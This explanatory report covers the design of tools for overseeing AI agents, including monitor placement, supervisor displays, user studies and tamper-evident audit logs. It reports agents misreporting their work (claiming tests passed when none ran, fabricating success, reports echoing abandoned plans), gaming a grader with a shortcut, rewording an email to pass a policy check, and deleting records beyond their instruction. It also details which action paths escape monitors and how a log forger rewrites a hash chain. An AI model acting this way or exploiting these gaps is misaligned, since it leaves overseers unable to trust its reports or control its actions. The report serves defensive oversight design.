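# Design requirements for tools that oversee AI agents: visibility, auditability, completeness and low overhead

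## What do oversight tools for AI agents do, and what is asked of them?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, has it carried out, and reads the result before choosing again. Agents write and run software, answer customers, search company databases and move money, often without a person approving each step. An oversight tool is software that people use to supervise agents. Such tools are often expected to show what an agent is doing now, keep a record that someone can examine later, miss nothing, and add little delay or cost. These demands conflict, so much of the design work is deciding how much of one to give up for another.

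Oversight has become more pressing as agents have moved from reading to acting. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that between November 2024 and February 2026, "action" tools, which edit files, run code or make payments, rose from 27 to 65 percent of the tools agents use. A mistaken action can do more harm than a bad summary, which wastes the reader's time, because an agent can send money to the wrong person before anyone checks.

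### One refund case

A hypothetical company that sells household goods uses 200 agents to handle refunds. Each agent handles 20 cases a day and makes 20 tool calls per case, for a total of 80,000 tool calls a day. A tool call is a request by the model to do something outside itself, such as query a database, run a command or send an email. The model can only produce text, so ordinary software around it, called the harness, runs its tool calls, passes it context and stores its memory. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) similarly divides agents into a model, a framework that executes tools and a control loop that joins the two.

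A customer writes that her 60-euro kettle arrived with a cracked lid and asks for a refund. The harness sends the model the company's instructions, her message and a list of the available tools. The model replies with a request to look up the order. The harness runs the query, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. The model then requests, in turn, the delivery record, the customer's earlier refunds and the text of the refund policy. At the twelfth call, the model writes a short script to calculate how much of a discount voucher to subtract, and the harness runs it on the company's server. At the seventeenth, the model requests a 54-euro refund through the payment service. The last three calls email the customer, correct the stock count and close the case. The trace of the run is the time-ordered list of all these model calls, tool calls and results. The record is the part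 of the trace that the company stores.

Nobody wrote down those twenty steps beforehand. In *Towards an Agent Operating System*, Steinder and Franke (2026) describe an agent as a program that runs in a loop whose length, cost and path are unknown in advance, because the model determines them at each turn. They compare the tool call with the system call, which is the only permitted way for an ordinary program to reach the core of the operating system. A specification defines a system call's effects exactly, whereas a tool has a natural-language description that the model must interpret. They give the example of an agent that deletes records in bulk because it took an instruction to clean up old ones as permission. Many effects of tool calls are irreversible. They also cite evidence that capable agents under pressure sometimes fabricate success or hide failure, so the company cannot establish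 what happened in the kettle case by asking the agent.

### Showing, recording and intervening

Three people might take an interest in the payment of 54 euros. The supervisor, who is responsible for watching the agents and stepping in, wants to see a payment while it is under way, so the tool has to show it. An accountant wants to know six weeks later why the sum was 54 euros and not 60, so the tool has to keep a record. The head of finance wants any refund above 200 euros to wait for a person's approval, so the tool has to intervene. A tool can do any one of these without the others.

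*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes monitoring from record-keeping with the example of a messaging application, where a filter can delete harmful messages instantly even if nobody keeps a log of the conversation. The paper notes that some cloud providers already sold business customers access to language models with monitoring for abuse but no lasting logs. A company can also store every trace without anyone looking at them until a customer complains.

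Intervention requires a synchronous check, which the action must wait for. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes the usual cycle. The monitor, a program that checks the agent's activity automatically, suspends the tool call, works out what state the call would produce, and tests that state against a policy. If the state is acceptable, the call goes ahead. If not, the monitor discards it and sends the agent an explanation so it can try something else. An asynchronous check, which runs during or after the action, does not delay the agent but cannot stop an action such as a payment.

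*Kairos* (2026) describes an option between these two, in which a monitor holds an action's effect in a staging area and releases it later or never. *Kairos* points out that the monitor must tell the agent when it has refused an effect, or the agent will carry on as though the effect had occurred. In the kettle case, the agent would write to the customer that her money was on its way.

### Where a tool can sit

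A tool can capture only what passes the point where it is installed, and there are four such points. The first is inside the agent's framework, or harness. The second is at a gateway, which relays tool calls to the programs that execute them. The third is at the boundary of the operating system and the network, where every opened file and every connection leaves some trace. The fourth is at the service that receives the action, which here is the payment company.

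In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (2026) worked out what the first three of these positions cover. They listed 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, then derived which paths cross each position. The voucher script from the twelfth call shows why coverage differs between positions.

| Position | What it can read | What it captures of the voucher script | Paths checked, of 15, according to Toyoda and colleagues |
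|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's framework | Tool name, arguments, session | The command that starts the script | 5 |
| Gateway | Content and headers of the calls sent through it | Nothing | 1 in the simplest set-up, 3 if local tools also go through it |
| Operating system and network boundary | Files, processes, connections | Each file the script opens and each connection it makes | 13, and a further one in some deployments |
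| Receiving service | Requests that reach that service | Nothing, unless the script contacts the service | Outside the analysis |

Here, wider coverage comes with less context. Monitoring at the operating system captures the most paths, but its events do not include the tool name or session and are mixed with events from unrelated programs. They could show that a process read a file of vouchers, but would hardly show that it did so for a customer with a broken kettle. Combining a gateway with checks in the harness does not close the gap either, because five paths escape both, including background processes that outlive the call that started them and jobs that the agent hands to a scheduler. The combination adds detail about the same actions rather than covering more of them.

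These counts are upper limits, and they rest mostly on analysis. The trials by Toyoda and colleagues used 15 actions that exercised only four of the 15 paths. In the trial that combined harness checks with a gateway, eight of the 15 actions took effect without any check. ActPlane, the operating-system control they installed, also missed eight actions, including all seven tool calls, because it had no probe at the places those calls went through. Someone who buys a tool for its position should therefore ask which events it actually reads there.

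The receiving service has a narrow but independent view. Chan and colleagues observe that a service provider knows only what concerns its own service, whereas the company that runs the agent has access to all the agent's inputs and outputs. The payment company can establish that 54 euros left the account, however the request arrived, but not whether the kettle was broken.

### The four requirements and their units

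A tool's visibility is how well and how quickly it lets a supervisor learn an agent's current state. It can be measured by the number of seconds between a change in that state and the supervisor learning of it, and by the share of questions about the state that the supervisor answers correctly. Visibility conflicts with completeness because people read slowly. At ten seconds a call, reading 80,000 calls would take 28 people a full eight-hour day, so a usable display has to leave most of them out.

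An agent's actions are auditable if a third party can establish from the record what happened, whether it broke a rule and who was responsible. The natural measure of auditability is the share of sampled cases in which an outsider who has only the record answers those questions correctly. *Auditable Agents* (2026) divides auditability into five dimensions. Greater auditability tends to add overhead and reduce the customer's privacy, because judging the kettle refund may require the full text of her message and of the policy as the agent read it.

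Completeness is the percentage of relevant actions that the tool captures, across all agents and all routes of action. It is difficult to calculate because the total must include the actions that the tool missed. Completeness conflicts with both visibility and auditability when the missing actions are at the operating-system level, because each additional event recorded there adds bulk but little meaning.

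Overhead is the delay, computing, storage and human time that the tool adds, measured in milliseconds per call, money per day and minutes of staff time. Delay is best measured by p95 latency, the delay that 95 percent of calls stay within, because an average can hide a slow minority. Srikumar and Nguyen find costs at every stage, from keeping the logs to running the automatic checks and paying people to review what the checks flag. Keeping overhead low conflicts with the other requirements because the obvious ways to reduce it, such as recording only a sample of calls or checking a payment after it has gone out, each weaken another requirement.

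### Where the requirements come from

Completeness has the longest history of the four. Around 1970 the United States Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but had reason to fear that one of them would write a program to seize control of it. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed building such systems around a reference monitor, which compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what the user behind it may do. Anderson set three conditions for the mechanism. It must be tamper-proof. It must always run, since any program exempt from it becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standard. It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

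Anderson applied the conditions to a Honeywell computer of the day. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but this confinement did not apply when the operating system acted on the user's behalf, so the check did not always run. Treating the operating system as the monitor would not have met the conditions either, because it and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to verify.

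Anderson (1972) wrote that efficiency becomes important when a model is turned into a design, though low overhead was not among the conditions. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, he warned that adding software controls to the machines then on sale would slow them considerably, and he preferred hardware built for the purpose.

Some of the conditions are easier to apply to agents than others. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) argues that a rule in the agent's instructions can never be tamper-proof, because it reaches the model in the same stream of text as the emails and web pages it should guard against, and any of these may override it. The monitor has to be outside the model and cover every path. Keeping it small is harder. Many current monitors are language models, because their rules concern what a message means and not its format. Steinder and Franke object that such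 monitors introduce chance into enforcement that should be deterministic. It is also hard to see how anyone could test one completely in Anderson's sense.

A reference monitor can work without anyone watching or any record being kept, so the closer precedent for visibility and auditability is the paper by Chan and colleagues. They use "visibility" more broadly, to mean information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used, and they have regulators and the public in mind as well as supervisors. They propose three kinds of measure. An agent identifier tells the other party that an agent is involved. In the kettle case, it could be a line in the request to the payment service, with a link to details of the agent's developer and permissions. Real-time monitoring flags problems as they occur and suits clear rules, such as spending limits, because someone or something must recognise the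 problem immediately. Activity logs keep certain inputs and outputs for use when harms take longer to appear.

Chan and colleagues compare measures by how intrusive their data collection is and how informative the results are. A log that records only that the agent used the payment tool is minimally intrusive but not very informative, while one that includes the customer's letter and the model's reasoning is considerably more of both. They don't name a correct balance, but suggest collecting more information for riskier activities. In a summary also titled *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan cautions that information reduces risk only when somebody acts on it, which applies to every tool of this kind.

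### Why not restrict agents instead?

The company could try to make bad refunds impossible by capping each payment at 100 euros, allowing payments only to the card that bought the goods, and cutting scripts off from the network. These constraints take effect before the money leaves and need no one's attention. Srikumar and Nguyen consider it reasonable to object that the company should spend its money on them instead of on monitoring. They answer that constraints assume the failures can be predicted, so monitoring is there to catch the rest.

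This answer is good but incomplete. Suppose the refund agents begin to approve every claim in which the customer mentions a lawyer. Each payment is under the cap and goes to the right card, so no restriction is triggered, and only someone who compares many cases will notice. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a language for writing agent permissions, concedes that a monitor cannot enforce a rule that is missing from its policy. It also concedes that a monitor can follow its rules perfectly and still let a message go to a false address supplied by a compromised directory. Stricter rules would not fully solve the problem, because whether an action is proper often depends on intentions that no one can specify in advance, as *Kairos* argues. A monitor that can only allow or refuse will therefore block legitimate work or let attacks pass.

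Watching is still not enough. The pattern with the lawyers comes to light only if somebody looks for patterns, and by then the company has paid. Where the harm is foreseeable and irreversible, a cap is more useful than an excellent record of the loss. Restrictions can also make oversight easier, a point missing from both the objection and the usual answer to it. In one of their set-ups, Toyoda and colleagues blocked all direct network connections, and an independent sensor in the operating system confirmed that the agent's two attempted connections had failed. A refund agent doesn't need such connections, and blocking them leaves its supervisors with one fewer route to watch.

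## What does a supervisor need to see while an agent is working?

A supervisor watches an agent to decide whether to step in. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, name four conditions for doing this well: the supervisor must have access to the relevant facts, be able to change what happens, control their own attention, and want to do the job properly. A display mainly serves the first condition, but designers should also judge it by the second, because facts that could never change what the supervisor does only take up space on the screen.

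### The present state of an agent

According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a person who approves an agent's actions has to keep track of its goals, plan, current state of execution and past actions. Someone who may have to stop a payment also needs to know which action is about to happen, what the agent is permitted to do, how much it has spent and whether it is waiting for anybody. The table shows these facts for the kettle case just before the seventeenth call, when the agent has requested the refund but the money has not moved.

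| Element | In the kettle case | Where the tool gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Settle a claim for a cracked kettle | Customer's message, company's instructions |
| Plan | Pay, email the customer, correct the stock, close the case | Text written by the model |
| Current step | Sixteen calls finished, the seventeenth requested | Harness |
| Pending action | Refund of 54 euros to the customer's card | Harness or gateway |
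| Permissions held | Refunds of up to 200 euros without approval | Settings of the harness and the payment service |
| Spending | Cost of the model so far; no money refunded yet | Harness, payment service |
| Waiting | No, because the sum is below the approval limit | Harness |

The last row should have its own place on the screen because, in a scrolling log, an agent that needs a person's approval looks much like one that is waiting for a slow database or one that has crashed. Permissions and spending should appear beside their limits, since "16 calls" is hard to interpret unless the supervisor knows that the agent may make 40. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, include such budgets among the controls that people should set before a run begins.

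The supervisor also needs to be able to act on what the screen shows. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, asks for an interface that shows selected parts of the process, suggests possible steps, and lets people start, end and reverse an intervention quickly. In one of his examples, a driver halts an automatic parking manoeuvre while a group of small children passes, and the car then continues. The refund company would want its supervisor to be able to pause and resume a single payment in the same way, because a sensible supervisor will hesitate to press a button that stops all 200 agents.

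Controls can also block actions that an agent needs to take. Removing its permission to pay, for example, prevents correct refunds as well as wrong ones. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) therefore reports the share of unwanted actions that a system blocks, the share of required actions that still go through, and the time people spend on rules and prompts.

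### Freshness

Freshness is the time from an event to its appearance on the supervisor's display. It is only one part of the delay. A supervisor can stop an action if

display delay + time to notice + time to decide + time for the stop to take effect < time until the action is irreversible.

Suppose the company's display refreshes every 30 seconds, and the supervisor needs 20 seconds to notice an odd refund, 40 to decide and 5 to send the stop. Stopping the refund could then take up to 95 seconds, but the payment service moves the money in two. Even if the display had no delay, the supervisor would be more than a minute late. Payments therefore need a synchronous check, which holds the money until the check is finished, and the freshness of the display helps determine how long the customer waits. A 30-second delay is acceptable for catching an agent that repeats the same failed query for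 ten minutes.

Delay also makes the display wrong. Spread evenly over an eight-hour day, 400 calls per agent come to one every 72 seconds. If the display always lagged by 30 seconds, each agent's entry would be out of date for 30 of every 72 seconds, so about 83 of the 200 entries would be out of date at any moment. If the feed breaks, a frozen entry looks the same as an idle agent. A low-overhead remedy is to show the age of the newest event beside each agent and have the harness send a signal at fixed intervals even when nothing happens.

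There is no generally accepted figure for how up to date a display must be. Passi and Singh want cues to reach people while they can still change the agent's course, but they don't specify a time in seconds. The inequality suggests that a company should set a separate figure for each kind of action.

### Does a detailed display help people find errors?

A tool that satisfies the list above by showing everything soon gives the supervisor too much to read. Passi and Singh describe a test in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, had to find which two birthplaces of American presidents are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

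Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser, runs code and handles files, has a more orderly display. The user sees the task, the plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, screenshots and a live view of the browser. The agent asks for approval before an irreversible action. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) examined how well people could find the agent's errors. They ran three studies of 12 people each, with 28 participants in total because eight people took part in both of the first two. All the participants worked for a large technology company and had used agents before.

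In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. They had to put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart, collect every tuna appetiser from a recipe website, and work out what a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Excluding runs that hit technical faults or ran out of time, one of nine pizza orders was wrong, as were five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve aquarium calculations. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent could not find the youth price and made an estimate. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

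In the one pizza order that failed, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held two. A longer log would not have helped, because the log was wrong. A line showing the cart's actual contents, taken from the restaurant's page after the last call, would have exposed the error. In the kettle case, the equivalent is to show the amount the payment service reports having paid beside the amount the agent claims to have refunded.

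Most participants found the text, screenshots and plans wordy or repetitive. Eight of the twelve also wanted to leave the slow agent running and come back to it later. A display of the current state therefore has to make sense to someone returning from other work who missed the last ten minutes.

The second study tested three shorter displays, which the researchers prepared by hand. Participants saw a finished task and had to decide whether the agent's answer was right. One display was a flowchart of the agent's main actions. Another, called citation, was a short written justification whose underlined phrases opened the matching screenshots. The third, called specification, listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, for example that a family wanted no guest tickets with its museum membership.

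Participants made 23 judgements of wrong answers with each display. They recognised the answer as wrong in 9 (39 percent) with the flowchart, 12 (52 percent) with the citations and 15 (65 percent) with the specification. Each display came with its own tasks, so harder questions may explain part of the gap. The specification also took longest, at 525 seconds per answer compared with about 390 for each of the others.

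Participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process had looked reasonable. A flowchart can show that an agent visited sensible websites in a sensible order without showing what it misread there. But participants also felt lost when they couldn't see the process. They went back to the full trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. The eight participants who ranked the displays by how well they supported checking put the original Magentic-UI display first, although the group as a whole liked it least.

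For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the specification into the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and a click led to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this display and four with a close copy of the original display. Half of the answers were wrong.

### How to read the results

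The study reports its results as Hedges' g, an effect size. It expresses the difference between two averages in units of the spread among individual results:

g = J × (average with new display − average with old display) / s

Here s is the standard deviation, and J is a correction slightly below 1 for small samples. Participants who correctly recognised a wrong answer took 229.6 seconds on average with the new display and 270.8 with the old one. Dividing the difference of −41.2 seconds by a standard deviation of about 62 gives −0.67, and the correction brings it to −0.65. The study follows the usual convention that 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

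| Measure | Old display | New display | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds taken to recognise a wrong answer | 270.8 | 229.6 | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7, when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Each interval gives the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. The interval for time includes zero, so the saving of 41 seconds could be due to chance. The interval for accuracy runs from a medium loss to a large gain, so the study gives no good reason to believe that the new display makes people more accurate, but it doesn't rule that out. Of the three effects, only the rise in misplaced confidence has an interval that excludes zero, and the margin is very small.

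We can calculate from the published averages that participants caught the same number of errors with the old and new displays, 13 of the 24 wrong answers. Accuracy rose from 35 to 37 correct judgements out of 48 only because participants accepted two more correct answers with the new display.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of programmers working with an agent, distinguishes three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how careful and successful people think their check was. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly did to look for evidence, and effective oversight is whether they found and fixed a planted defect. In the third Magentic-UI study, perceived oversight rose in cases where people were wrong, while effective oversight did not change. A company that asks its supervisors whether they like a new dashboard is measuring perceived oversight.

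Samples of 12 can show that a failure happens and suggest how, but not how often it happens, especially among people who have never used an agent. One cart with a missing item proves that a log can mislead someone who reads it. Participants in the third study could use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference in results between the two displays. The ticks were also based on the agent's trace, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met received a green tick. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the ticks contributed to the false confidence.

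### What agents write about their own work

A display built on an agent's account of its work can be no better than that account. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such accounts with what happened in 5,851 sessions of software developers using coding agents. The model writes a closing report for the developer, while the harness independently logs each tool call as it occurs.

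A typical session contained 59 actions, and a typical report made four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4 percent of the actions. A language model tried to reconstruct the kinds of action in the log from the report alone and scored 0.20, where 1 would be a perfect match. No human attempted this, so the score is an estimate of what a person could recover.

A summary can reasonably leave actions out, since a report that mentioned all 59 would be as long as the log. But a supervisor can't treat a sparse report as a warning sign. When the developer later changed or removed a session's code, the report had left out only about 1.6 percentage points more of the actions than reports from other sessions.

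Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also asked whether reports drift towards the plan. They reduced the plan (P), the log (L) and the report (R) to sequences of broad action types such as read, write and execute. LCS stands for the length of the longest series of steps that two sequences share in the same order, and |P| and |R| are the numbers of steps in the plan and the report. Then

divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

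repair = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

Suppose the refund agent plans to read the order, read the policy, execute the voucher script and write a case note, but skips the script. Three of the four planned steps appear in the log, so divergence is 0.25. If the agent then reports that it read the order, executed the script and wrote the note, all three reported steps are in the plan, but only two are in the log. Repair is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33. A positive value means that the report matches the plan more closely than what the agent did.

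Across the 2,327 sessions that had all three records, the median repair was zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But repair rose with divergence (rank correlation 0.55). When agents had departed furthest from their plans, their reports tended to resemble the abandoned plan. This is a problem for supervisors, who most need an accurate account when the agent has left its plan.

The study's evidence on individual claims is weaker. A language model judged whether the log supported each claim, but when the researchers coded 99 of the claims by hand, their verdicts agreed with the model's little better than chance. The model accepted 67 percent of the claims and the researchers accepted 36 percent. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusion about how often reports are false, though individual cases are clear. In one session, the agent reported that all tests had passed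 when it had run none. All the sessions came from coding agents, 83 percent of them from Claude Code, so the proportions may differ for agents that handle refunds.

In the kettle case table, only the plan came from the model. Many displays mix the model's running commentary with events the harness recorded in a single column of text. The two should at least look different, so that the supervisor can tell which lines are the model's own account.

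### What to look for in a biology laboratory

A supervisor has to understand the work to know which cues deserve attention. Passi and Singh, writing for the research institute Data & Society, did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on routine analyses. They conclude that effective oversight requires a supervisor to know what the system can and can't do, observe its actions, control its behaviour, and intervene in time. Timely intervention depends on the other three, since a pause button is of little use to someone who can't tell when to press it. In their view, developers tend to supply buttons and approval prompts but neglect knowledge and observation, partly because a prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done.

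In one of the laboratory's tests, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The proper method is to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the flies. The agent instead used a single fly to represent the group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the result fell within the permitted margin and was marked correct. The lead researcher found the shortcut only when the team reviewed how the agent had done the work.

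Another task was to label when a walking fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. The researcher used a plot of two lines, one for the left front leg and one for the right, to check at a glance whether the agent's data fit a fact about flies. Their legs alternate as they walk, so one line should rise as the other falls. If it doesn't, something went wrong before the labelling started.

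Even a good cue, such as this plot, can miss failures that nobody had in mind when choosing it. Of the two programming languages involved, Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one. An agent that overlooks this when passing data between them shifts every label by one video frame, yet the program runs without an error and the plot still looks plausible.

Passi and Singh recommend transparency that is "actionable, not exhaustive". For refunds, a tool might mark any refund that exceeds the price paid, a second or later refund on the same order, or a complaint of damage made before the delivery date. How many such marks a person can attend to is a separate problem. The fieldwork supports the general idea better than any particular display. It comes from one laboratory, whose team examines runs afterwards rather than live, so the advice on live monitoring is partly an extrapolation.

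### Do current interfaces push people out of the loop?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that layout is only part of the problem, because a person who supervises an agent does less of the underlying work, loses practice at it and becomes worse at recognising mistakes. A more reliable agent also gives the supervisor fewer occasions to stay alert. Current interfaces make this worse by requiring the same person to pursue a goal, approve a stream of requests and judge their safety all at once. The paper also describes a possible feedback loop in which tired people approve fluent plans, developers treat the approvals as a sign of quality, and training then produces agents whose plans are easier to approve without scrutiny.

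Mitchell and colleagues propose several changes to the interface. For example, an agent could present a finished unit of work for review as a whole, or the supervisor could record a judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation. But they hold that better tools are only part of the solution, because explanations rely on the attention and skill that prolonged use of AI wears down, and no interface can make up for a supervisor who is exhausted or doesn't know the work. They therefore also propose breaks, rotation between tasks, and regular practice without AI.

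Some of the evidence on design favours their view. In the Magentic-UI studies, people using the most carefully developed display caught no more errors and were more confident in their mistakes. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also cite a comparison of strategies for overseeing agents that operate a computer. By their summary, the choice of strategy affected how much users were exposed to problematic actions more than how well they could correct them. If that holds generally, a company gains more from arranging the work so that fewer bad actions reach the supervisor than from relying on the supervisor to correct them.

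Asking people to check more does not look promising. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to oversee an AI system's marking of 82 test answers, less than 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline cases or on answers where they expected the system to be weak. They wanted an interface to give them a clear role, insight into how the system reaches its decisions, a meaningful contribution to the work, and contact with colleagues and with the AI. The study looked at marking rather than agent supervision, but someone supervising 200 refund agents faces the same temptation to read everything.

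The stronger claim, that overseeing agents damages the ability to oversee them, has less direct support. Mitchell and colleagues draw on older kinds of automation, people's accounts of their own fatigue, and a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Their paper does not test the proposed remedies. The Magentic-UI sessions lasted an hour, far too short to reveal a loss of skill. The laboratory fieldwork agrees with Mitchell and colleagues' paper but does not independently confirm it, since Samir Passi is an author of both.

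The disappointing displays also reorganised the agent's own account, and their ticks repeated its mistakes. The cart's real contents and the plot of the fly's legs let a person compare the agent's work with something other than its own account. That makes them a better model for the refund company's screen than another summary of the trace. The studies described here do not test such a screen with a supervisor watching many live agents, so the company would have to run that trial itself and count the wrong refunds that people catch.

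## What must a record contain to show later what an agent did?

A supervisor who doubts an agent while it is running can check the shopping cart or the payment service directly. An auditor who examines the case six weeks later may have only the record, and often nobody can fill its gaps. *Auditable Agents* therefore starts from the verdict an auditor has to reach and derives from it what the record must contain.

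### The five parts of a verdict

Suppose one of the refund agents pays a customer 640 euros for an oven that arrived with a broken door. The company requires a person's approval before any refund above 200 euros. An auditor's verdict on the payment takes the form

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here s is the action, c is the context in which the agent took it, ν is whether the action complied with a stated policy, r is the component or chain of components responsible for the action, and σ is the record's protection against alteration. Each part depends on a different property of the record, and these properties are the five dimensions of auditability.

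| Part of the verdict | Dimension | What the auditor needs to establish about the oven | A record that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action (s) | Action recoverability | The agent paid 640 euros, to which card and for which order | Logs a call to the payment tool without the amount |
| Context (c) | Lifecycle coverage | Whether the agent had already tried and met a refusal | Logs only the attempt that succeeded |
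| Compliance (ν) | Policy checkability | Whether a person approved the refund before the payment | Has no field for approvals |
| Responsibility (r) | Responsibility attribution | Who or what set the payment in motion | Names the agent that paid, but not the agent that gave it the task |
| Integrity (σ) | Evidence integrity | Nobody has changed the entries since | Sits in a database table that staff can edit |

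A record can do well on one dimension and badly on another. In an example from *Auditable Agents*, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites the text, and a person approves the new version. If the record contains only the email that was sent, an auditor can't tell whether it was routine or the agent reworded it to get past the check. When a phase is missing from the record, the auditor also can't tell whether it never happened or wasn't recorded. Marking the start and end of every phase might resolve this, but the paper leaves it as an open problem.

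*Auditable Agents* argues that five dimensions are enough because each part of the verdict needs exactly one of them. It treats privacy as a limit on how people may collect evidence, and timeliness as an aspect of policy checkability. The strength of this argument depends on the choice of verdict, and the paper acknowledges that it has no formal proof of completeness. The framework is still useful as a checklist, because if any of the five is missing, an obvious question about the oven goes unanswered.

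### When the record cannot decide

Checking a policy against a record can have three results: the agent complied, it violated the policy, or the record cannot settle the matter. *Auditable Agents* states the condition for the third result as a proposition. Let F be the set of fields needed to decide policy π, and let L be the record. Then

if some field f in F is missing from every entry in L that could bear on π, then π(L) = ⊥

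where ⊥ means undecidable. The rule about large refunds needs at least four fields: the amount, the time of payment, the approver and the time of approval. Suppose the company logs the tool name, arguments, result and time of every call, but its managers give their approvals in a separate chat application. The record then has the first two fields and lacks the others. At 80,000 calls a day, it gains 2.4 million entries in 30 days without becoming any more useful for this question.

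The proof is short because the paper defines a policy as decidable only if the record has all the required fields. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives a more intuitive reason. Two histories can leave identical records even if a manager approved the oven refund at 10:02 in one and nobody approved it in the other. Any rule that uses only the record must give the same answer for both, so a definite answer would be wrong for one of them. The missing field doesn't matter for the kettle refund, because 54 euros is below the limit and the amount alone is enough to determine compliance. The company should therefore work out which fields it needs to record for each kind of refund.

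Existing logs often omit information needed to show what an agent did. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes a study in which Kekatos and colleagues used a program to check existing agent logs against rules about sequences of events. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. With general-purpose rules, the program caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3 percent of harmless runs.

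A record needs more than a field called "approved", because it matters who fills that field in. Zhao and colleagues describe an invented case in which an agent emails documents to people outside a firm. The firm's policy requires a person to approve a grant beforehand that names the recipient and the exact file, and a separate authorization server records these grants. For one email, the logs of the agent, the server and the mail gateway agree, so the email complied. For another, the agent's log shows that someone clicked a confirmation in the chat window, but the server has no matching grant. If the server's log is complete for the period, that email violated the policy.

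In a third case, the server's log for the relevant hour has been lost. Zhao and colleagues hold that reporting a violation would be a mistake, because the grant may have existed even though it is absent from the record. Losing the log is a separate failure of record-keeping.

The approval for the oven should come from a system that the agent doesn't control, and it should specify the order, the card and the amount. Even this approval would not show what the manager understood when approving the order. The method also works only for rules that a program can check from recorded fields. A rule such as "be fair to the customer" would still require judgement, and *Auditable Agents* leaves such rules for later research.

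### Protecting the record from alteration

Even a complete record is weak evidence if someone could have edited it before the audit. *Auditable Agents* distinguishes four levels of protection.

| Level | Protection | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 0, none | Nothing prevents or reveals changes | Anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed |
| 1, append-only | The storage system prevents people from deleting or reordering entries | Readers must trust the storage system and whoever runs it |
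| 2, hash-chained | Each entry contains a digest of the one before | Someone who controls the whole log can recalculate the chain |
| 3, signed | The writer signs entries or batches with a secret key, and others can check the signature | Whoever holds the key can sign false entries |

A digest is a short string that a hash function calculates from a text. The usual function, SHA-256, produces 64 characters, and nobody knows how to find two texts that give the same result. A toy function shows how the chain works. It multiplies the previous digest by 7, adds the refund amount and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from an agreed value of 005.

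| Entry | Refund in euros | Previous digest | Calculation | New digest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 | 005 | 7 × 5 + 54 = 89 | 089 |
| 2 | 640 | 089 | 7 × 89 + 640 = 1,263 | 263 |
| 3 | 31 | 263 | 7 × 263 + 31 = 1,872 | 872 |

Suppose someone changes the 640 euros to 140 so that the refund appears to be below the approval limit. Recalculating entry 2 gives 763, but the stored digest is 263, so the check fails. If the forger replaces the stored digest with 763, the check fails at entry 3, which still has 263 as its previous digest. Deleting entry 2 also makes the check fail, because the previous digest in entry 3 no longer matches the entry before it. The toy function is too weak for real use, since a refund of 1,640 euros would also produce 263. SHA-256 prevents such substitutions in practice.

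The authorization system for agents described in *aiAuthZ* (2026) also gives each entry a sequence number. Its verification program finds the first break in the chain and reports whether the cause is a missing number, a wrong digest of the previous entry or altered contents. Because the chain covers digests of the stored content and not the content itself, the company could erase a customer's letter when its retention period ends and still verify the chain.

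The forger's remaining option is to recalculate everything after the change. Entry 3 then ends in 372, and the forged chain passes every internal check. According to *aiAuthZ*, the only way to detect such a rewrite is to compare the log with a copy of the latest digest kept elsewhere. If the company had sent 872 to its auditor that evening, the mismatch with 372 would expose the forgery.

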